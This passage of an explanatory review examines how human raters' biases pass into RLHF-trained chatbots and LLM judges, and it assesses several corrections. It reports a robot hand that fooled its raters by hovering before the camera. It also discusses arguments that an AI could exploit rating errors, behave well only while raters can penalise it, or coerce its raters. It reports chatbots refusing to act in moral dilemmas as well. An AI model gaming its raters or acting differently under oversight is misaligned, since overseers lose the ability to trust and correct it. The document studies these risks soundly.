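In the last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the version that was only pretrained did not. Centaur, a version tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments, did not either.

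This is fairly good evidence that tuning a chatbot can create biases, at least in one family of models. It doesn't isolate the effect of raters, because such tuning can combine example answers, preference pairs and the company's own rules about caution. Training Centaur on human decisions didn't produce the biases, but people may reward an adviser for caution that they wouldn't show themselves. For example, a rater might mark down an answer that tells a stranger to confront their boss. This guess would explain how human feedback could produce a yes–no bias that people don't have.

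Thirteen moral dilemmas is a small set. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 218, each in two versions. In one, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you tell them to, and the model must say whether you would. In the other, the friend will do it unless you stop them, and the model must again say whether you would. If the model answers "no" to both, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

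The share of such double refusals ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and in all three families tested the larger model had fewer. But "no" means inaction in both versions, so a bias toward the word "no" produces the same score as a bias against acting. Lee and colleagues also selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and these produced more double refusals than a random selection (about 30% compared with 17%). They didn't compare models before and after tuning, so the benchmark can't show whether human feedback causes the double refusals.

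### What would isolate the raters?

To isolate the effect of human feedback, researchers would train two copies of the same instruction-tuned model on the same answer pairs, one using ordinary raters' choices and the other using choices from raters who had seen the worked arithmetic. They would then give both copies the same bias tests. Any reliable difference between the copies would have to come from the labels. None of the chatbot experiments above made this comparison.

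The closest evidence from real people comes from Epping and colleagues' work on blood cells. Classifiers trained on labels that missed more cancerous cells also missed more of them. Horter and colleagues trained language models on biased choices, but they simulated the raters. So there is direct evidence that a shared labelling error can pass into an image classifier, but only indirect evidence that raters' cognitive biases have passed into chatbots.

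### Could a predictable error be fatal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, draws a darker conclusion from the same mechanism. His argument, which *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes in full, is number 20 on a list of reasons he expects AI alignment to fail. He says raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings includes the errors and gives high scores to situations that fool people. He argues that if an AI learned those ratings perfectly and maximized them, the raters would die.

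In a dialogue, Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong, in a predictable direction, would be catastrophic. John Wentworth replies that the errors would be fine if they were slight everywhere, but human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations, and a strong optimiser will search for those situations. Even ordinary memory is a poor guide. Wentworth says queuing took 95% of his time at theme parks but makes up about 30% of his memory of them.

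An early experiment with human feedback gives a small example of raters' errors passing into a trained model. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it.

Wentworth's extreme example is an AI that locks its raters into suits that press the approval button. Tyre objects that raters would punish such behaviour in training, which should teach the AI not to do it. Wentworth answers that an AI with a good model of the rating process could instead learn to avoid such behaviour only while real raters can still penalise it. Tyre doubts that training would remove every simpler motive the AI learned earlier, such as not hurting people.

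That disagreement matters more than the size of any rater's bias. Wentworth himself points out that Yudkowsky's claim covers what follows if an AI ends up strongly optimising for ratings, not whether training on ratings produces such an AI. A vividness bonus of 0.8 would give us chatbots that tell too many alarming stories. Extinction would require a far more capable system that pursues ratings for their own sake, and no study of raters tests whether training would produce one.

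The penalty for departing from the starting model also gives some protection, though much more against strange behaviour than against familiar faults. Suppose the starting model threatens its raters in one answer per billion. With λ = 0.1, threats would have to score about 2.1 higher than ordinary answers to become equally common (0.1 × ln 1,000,000,000). A vivid opening, which the model already writes often, would need only a slightly higher score. A smaller λ weakens the protection, and at λ = 0.01 threats would have to score only 0.21 higher.

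### The same number of wrong labels

A common reply to Yudkowsky is that neural networks tolerate many wrong labels. They can learn to read handwritten digits fairly well from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. If those twenty are spread evenly over the ten digits, a picture of a 7 gets three "7" labels and two for each other digit, so the correct label is still the most common.

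This works because the wrong labels are spread across different digits. If just over half of the 7s were labeled "1", the most common label would be wrong, and a network that learned its data well would call them 1s. That takes only slightly more than one wrong label for every right one, instead of twenty.

Preference pairs leave even less room, because there is only one wrong answer to choose. In the drug example, unbiased raters pick the plain answer 62% of the time. Swapping a random 20% of their labels lowers that to 57%, but the plain answer still leads by 0.3. The vividness bonus also changes about 20% of the labels, but all in the same direction, which puts the story ahead by 0.3. From an even start with λ = 0.1, a model trained on the randomly swapped labels would give the plain answer about 95% of the time, and one trained on the biased labels would give the story about as often.

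The reply therefore works well against random errors, and Wu's result supports it, since swapping labels mostly left the ranking intact. It does little to address errors that raters share, which are the kind Yudkowsky meant.

Strong optimisation can also exploit random errors. A reward model trained on limited data will overrate some answers by chance, and a search for the highest score will find them. If the model scores 1,000 equally good answers with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2, the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 0.65, nearly as much as the vividness bonus of 0.8. Four times as much data would typically halve the 0.65 but leave the bonus unchanged.

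## Can biased feedback be prevented or corrected?

More data won't remove an error that raters share, so developers have to change how raters choose, change what the reward model learns from their choices, or have a language model choose instead. Researchers have tried all three approaches, but rarely with working raters who compare chatbot answers.

### Screening and training raters

The evidence for screening is weak. Alsagheer and colleagues tested only ten people, and Draws and colleagues changed the task and the workers at the same time. Removing inconsistent raters can also remove a point of view from the data. Screening with trap items like the disease question would at least test for the error itself.

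Training annotators has clearer results, though they come from a driving game. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of short routes and asked which was better. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. Suppose one route picks up two coins while leading away from the goal, and another collects nothing but gets much closer. The coin route has the higher score so far, but the direct route can lead to a higher final score. Either score is a reasonable basis for choosing, but an algorithm built on one will infer people's values incorrectly if they used the other.

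The researchers tried to get people to use whichever standard the algorithm assumed. They displayed the relevant score beside each route, taught people beforehand how to calculate it, or reworded the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" when the standard was the score so far, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" when it was the final score. The table shows the share of choices that fitted the intended standard, without and with each change.

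| Change | People per group | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed scores | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the scores had a large effect even though nobody told people to use them. But displaying them requires knowing the true value of each route, and in practice developers don't. The equivalent for the disease question is to show raters the worked arithmetic, but a developer who has the arithmetic could mark the answers without raters.

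The wording result is uncertain because the group with the ten-point gain had only nine people. They made 437 choices, but if the correlation between one person's choices is 0.1, those provide only as much information as about 76 independent choices, and the gain is only 1.3 standard errors. By the same calculation, the effect of training people to use the score so far is solid, at about three standard errors. But the trained groups were also asked a more direct question ("which path has the highest score so far?"), so the training may not explain the whole effect.

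People can also follow a rule without agreeing with it. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, people taught to use the final score averaged 6.3, while those taught to use the score so far averaged 4.2. The reward functions learned from the score-so-far group also performed comparatively poorly. A company that trains its raters to ignore anecdotes may therefore get very consistent labels even if it has chosen the wrong rule.

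### More time, and help from an AI

Extra time should help a rater who rushes, but it may do less for one checking an answer that already looks right, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias*, a study of 106 freelancers. Each got 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

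The group with the list got 73% of the questions right, the group without it got 74%, and GPT-4 alone got 75%. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research and did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. The list was part of the problem. Experts reviewed it for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

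People also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

A person can reasonably become more confident in a particular wrong answer. Suppose they give GPT-4 a 75% chance of being right, and research finds a contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Finding no contradiction should raise their confidence to 79%, and finding one should lower it to 50%. Across all the wrong answers, though, average confidence should fall to about 71%. In the experiment it rose, so people must have missed contradictions or given them too little weight.

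In an earlier experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, the same team showed people a short argument for each option. People who saw the arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

Raters who defer to the AI will look more accurate as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, a rater who approves everything is also right 95% of the time but catches no errors. Asking raters for their own answer first, as Recchia and colleagues did, doesn't stop them from drifting towards the AI's answer, but it gives the developer one judgement that the AI hasn't influenced.

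### Confidence and discussion

A rater's stated confidence is useful when it tracks accuracy, or when a project can correct it against gold-standard items, as Epping and colleagues did. But it can't reveal mistakes that people make confidently. If the 75 raters who choose "99%" in the disease example are as sure as the 25 who choose "2%", giving more weight to confident raters doesn't change the result.

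Discussion could do more, depending on how a group settles its disagreements. If a quarter of raters know the right answer, 76% of random groups of five will include at least one of them. If that person can show the others the arithmetic, the group may well accept the answer. If the group goes with the majority instead, it will be right only 10% of the time. So discussion looks more promising for errors that someone can demonstrate, like the one in the disease question, than for a shared preference for dramatic stories.

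### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues leave the raters alone and change how much the reward model learns from each choice. An LLM judge estimates the probability, D, that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. That probability then sets the rationality parameter for that one choice:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. For CogBias, the larger of the two question sets, θ was 0.40 and k was 30.

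If a rater picks "99%" in the disease example and the judge gives that choice a D of 0.6, then β = logistic(30 × (0.40 − 0.60)) = logistic(−6), or about 0.0025. If another rater picks "2%", with a D of 0.4, then β = logistic(0) = 0.5. While the reward model still scores the answers equally, each choice affects the scores in proportion to its β. Three raters who pick "99%" then have a combined weight of about 0.007, and the one who picks "2%" has a weight of 0.5, nearly 70 times as much. With a fixed β, the three would have three times the weight of the one.

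D is assigned to each choice rather than to the question, so a rater who avoids the tempting choice keeps their influence. On BRU, the smaller question set, scoring only the choices gave 54.6% accuracy, while scoring only how tempting the question was gave 9.4%, about the same as no correction.

To test the method, Horter and colleagues simulated biased raters. They trained a reward model on the simulated choices and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model. Mistral then answered held-out questions by choosing between the correct and the biased option. Before this training, it got 42.4% of the CogBias questions right.

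| Biased choices for each sound one | Accuracy, β fixed at 1 | Accuracy, β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The fixed-β column shows amplification. When 75% of the labels were biased, the model gave the biased answer about 98% of the time. Other fixed values of β did no better, and neither did random ones. Adjusting β prevented the collapse, but with five biased choices for each sound one, the result was only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

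The method also improved a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. It barely changed Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

On BRU, the adjusted model answered 49.2% of questions correctly, compared with about 10% for the fixed-β models. The adjusted model scored 8.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The test had only 21 questions, so each one counts for nearly five percentage points.

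### How much of the correction comes from the judge?

The correction depends mostly on how well the judge can tell biased answers from correct ones. For 21 of the 29 biases in CogBias, the judge did so more than 85% of the time, and accuracy on those biases rose by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For four biases, it did little better than chance, and accuracy rose by at most one point. If the judge gives both answers the same D, every choice gets the same β, and the three biased choices still outweigh the sound one.

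With k = 30, the formula gives almost no weight to any rater who disagrees with the judge. The simulated data contained both kinds of choice for every question, so the judge always had one to favour. A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone might have done as well. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with such a model.

The judge alone would be a demanding baseline for the trained model. It picked out the biased answer 82.2% of the time on validation questions, while the trained model reached 67.6% on the test questions. If the judge alone does better, the raters' choices are adding cost and error.

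The experiment also gave the method information that it wouldn't have in ordinary RLHF. Each pair had a known correct answer and a label for the bias it was meant to trigger. The researchers used 20 answered examples of each bias to find the biases for which the CogBias judge's scores tended to be backwards, and reversed those scores. They also used questions with known answers to choose θ and k. When a user asks for advice about a difficult colleague, nobody knows the right answer or which bias to look for.

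Horter and colleagues also tested a less accurate judge by adding random noise to its scores until it was right only 57% of the time. The weights were still slightly higher for sound choices than for biased ones, but the team only recalculated the weights and didn't train new models on them. Random noise is also easier to handle than a bias the judge shares with raters. A judge that favours vivid stories as much as raters do would give those choices a low D and full weight every time.

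### Modelling the error

Lowering β can weaken the effect of a biased choice but can't reverse it. If every rater picked "99%", there would be no votes for the correct answer, so lowering β couldn't recover it. The alternative is to identify the error and subtract it.

In 2019, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn people's decision-making procedures instead of assuming them. Horter and colleagues write that researchers doing such work often find that building in known biases improves what a model learns about people's values. They also cite Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human Irrationality* (2021) as evidence that modelling structured irrationality can work better than assuming perfect rationality.

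An annotator's errors can be informative if the model of those errors is correct. An annotator who always picked the answer they valued more would reveal only which of the two they preferred. But if annotators make fewer errors as the difference in value grows, their error rate also shows how large that difference is.

A wrong model of rater bias can do more harm than no model. In the vividness example, 57% of raters chose the story of the woman on the bus, which puts it ahead of the plain answer by about 0.3. If raters add 0.8 to an answer for being vivid, subtracting 0.8 correctly puts the plain answer ahead by 0.5.

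But suppose there is no such bias, and 57% chose the story because it helps patients to recognise an allergic reaction. The votes would be the same, but subtracting 0.8 would now put the worse answer ahead by 0.5. Any assumed bonus above 0.3 would reverse the ranking. With the penalty λ at 0.1, a model that told the story in 20% of its answers before training would tell it in about 0.2% afterwards.

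A developer can't tell from the choices alone which of these is true. They would need something like the vivid-or-plain experiment to measure the bonus, and would then have to assume that the bonus is the same for phone batteries as for allergic reactions.

### Could language models replace the raters?

Replacing raters with LLM judges is the most drastic correction, and people often justify it by showing that the judge agrees with human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. It leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the LLM matches the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater did. Because an LLM is cheaper, it gets an allowance of 10 to 20 percentage points. With a 20-point allowance, if the omitted expert did at least as well as the LLM on 80% of items, the LLM must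 do at least as well as the expert on significantly more than 60%. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six LLMs passed the test with at least one prompting method. None passed on MT-Bench, for which three experts had compared pairs of chatbot conversations. Of the ten datasets, MT-Bench is the most similar to the annotation work used to train a reward model.

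*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, works even when different people rated different items. The test replaces one human label per item with the LLM's and checks whether disagreement within the panel rises by no more than about 10%, for example from 0.40 to 0.44. Across pairings of 18 LLMs with 20 datasets, 35.3% passed, and 47.3% passed when each LLM used its best prompt.

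Neither test can detect a bias that most raters share. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. In the disease example, where 75 of 100 raters choose "99%", an LLM that also answers "99%" matches the group at least as well as any person does. An LLM that correctly answers "2%" fails the test because it matches the group only as well as the 25 people who agree with it.

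Omar and colleagues aim to preserve "the signal that the human annotators share", which includes any mistakes they share. To find out whether a judge is less biased than people, developers need questions with known answers or a trusted expert to compare it with. Calderon and colleagues' procedure allows comparison with an expert, but any bias the expert has then becomes part of the standard.

### The judges' own biases

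LLM judges are probably an improvement when a problem has a checkable answer. Horter and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5.2 recognised the biased answer in 98% of the BRU pairs overall, and in over 93% for every type of bias, including base-rate neglect. Older models were less reliable. *CogBias* (2026), a paper unrelated to the question set of the same name, cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It adds that both do better when the problem is expressed in counts of people.

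Findings on other biases, such as anchoring, are less consistent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes studies in which larger models, or those that reason before answering, were less prone to anchoring, and another in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) is about judges that see an earlier score before giving their own. A judge used to check a rater should therefore give its verdict before it sees the rater's.

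Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five LLMs released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt twice. Swapping the order changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 models, compared with 21 and 37 for two older ones. None of the new models was biased towards an answer that most people supposedly preferred.

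Emotional tone still swayed the newer judges as much as the older ones. It also swayed the cheaper models that the paper mainly studies, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model of this kind picked it 42% of the time, down from 99%.

A company that replaces its human raters with an automated judge to avoid a preference for sensational answers may end up with a judge that marks down emotional answers even when they are accurate. Some of that penalty may be fair, since the emotional rewrites could also have made the answers less clear, and Lukassen and colleagues had no human verdicts on the same pairs for comparison.

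Using several LLM judges wouldn't necessarily help, because the two kinds of model in that study tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly notes that combining judges and reversing the order of answers reduce the differences between judges but leave the biases they share. Its LLM judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with the answer's length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. LLM judges also tend to favour their own answers, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes, which is a problem if a judge is helping to train its own successor.

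### Who decides that a choice was biased?

Any correction that overrules raters can be called paternalistic. Horter and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking what it means to recover someone's true preference when it differs from the one they expressed. They answer that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

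That works for the disease question. A rater who picks "99%" isn't expressing a wish to misinform patients and would presumably welcome the correction. The user's interests matter too, since someone who has just tested positive needs the right number, and deferring to the rater's mistake doesn't respect anyone's autonomy.

It works less well elsewhere. BRU treats it as an error to continue something because of money already spent, but a person who finishes an evening course they dislike may care about keeping commitments. The formula also doesn't check whether the psychological experiments apply. It cuts the weight of any choice that the judge scores well above 0.40, including a sincere preference that the judge scores highly because it is unusual. Minority tastes are the most likely to lose weight if the judge learned what is normal from the majority.

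A developer could return flagged choices to the rater with the judge's reason attached, and let the rater change each choice or keep it. This follows Irving and Askell's idea of asking what people would say on reflection, and it leaves the final decision to the person whose preference it is.

However, people went along with suggestions in the experiments with AI-assisted labelling, so some raters would change their answer merely because a machine had queried it. The developer could measure this by also challenging a random sample of choices that the judge had not flagged. If raters reversed 60% of the flagged choices and 10% of the others, the judge would be finding real mistakes. If they reversed 60% and 50%, most of the reversals would come from raters giving way when challenged.

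None of this settles a case like the woman on the bus when both answers give the correct risk. The rater who prefers the story has made no identifiable error, and may say so when asked. If a developer still gives that choice less weight, the model learns the judge's taste instead of the rater's.
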